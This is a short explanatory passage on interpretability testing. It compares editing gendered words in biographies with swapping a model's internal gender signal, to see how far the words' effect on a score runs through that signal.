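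If she already has the edited biographies, she can measure the effect of each edit without a vector. A tested vector is still useful for biographies that nobody has edited, and for finding out how the words affect the score. Suppose changing all the gendered words lowers the score by 0.12. If swapping the model's internal signal of gender lowers it by about as much, and the swap leaves other concepts alone, the words probably act mainly through that signal. If the swap lowers the score by only 0.02, most of their effect probably comes through something else. Swapping the signal is the closest a tester can come to treating the model's perception of gender as the cause, which editing texts alone can't do.
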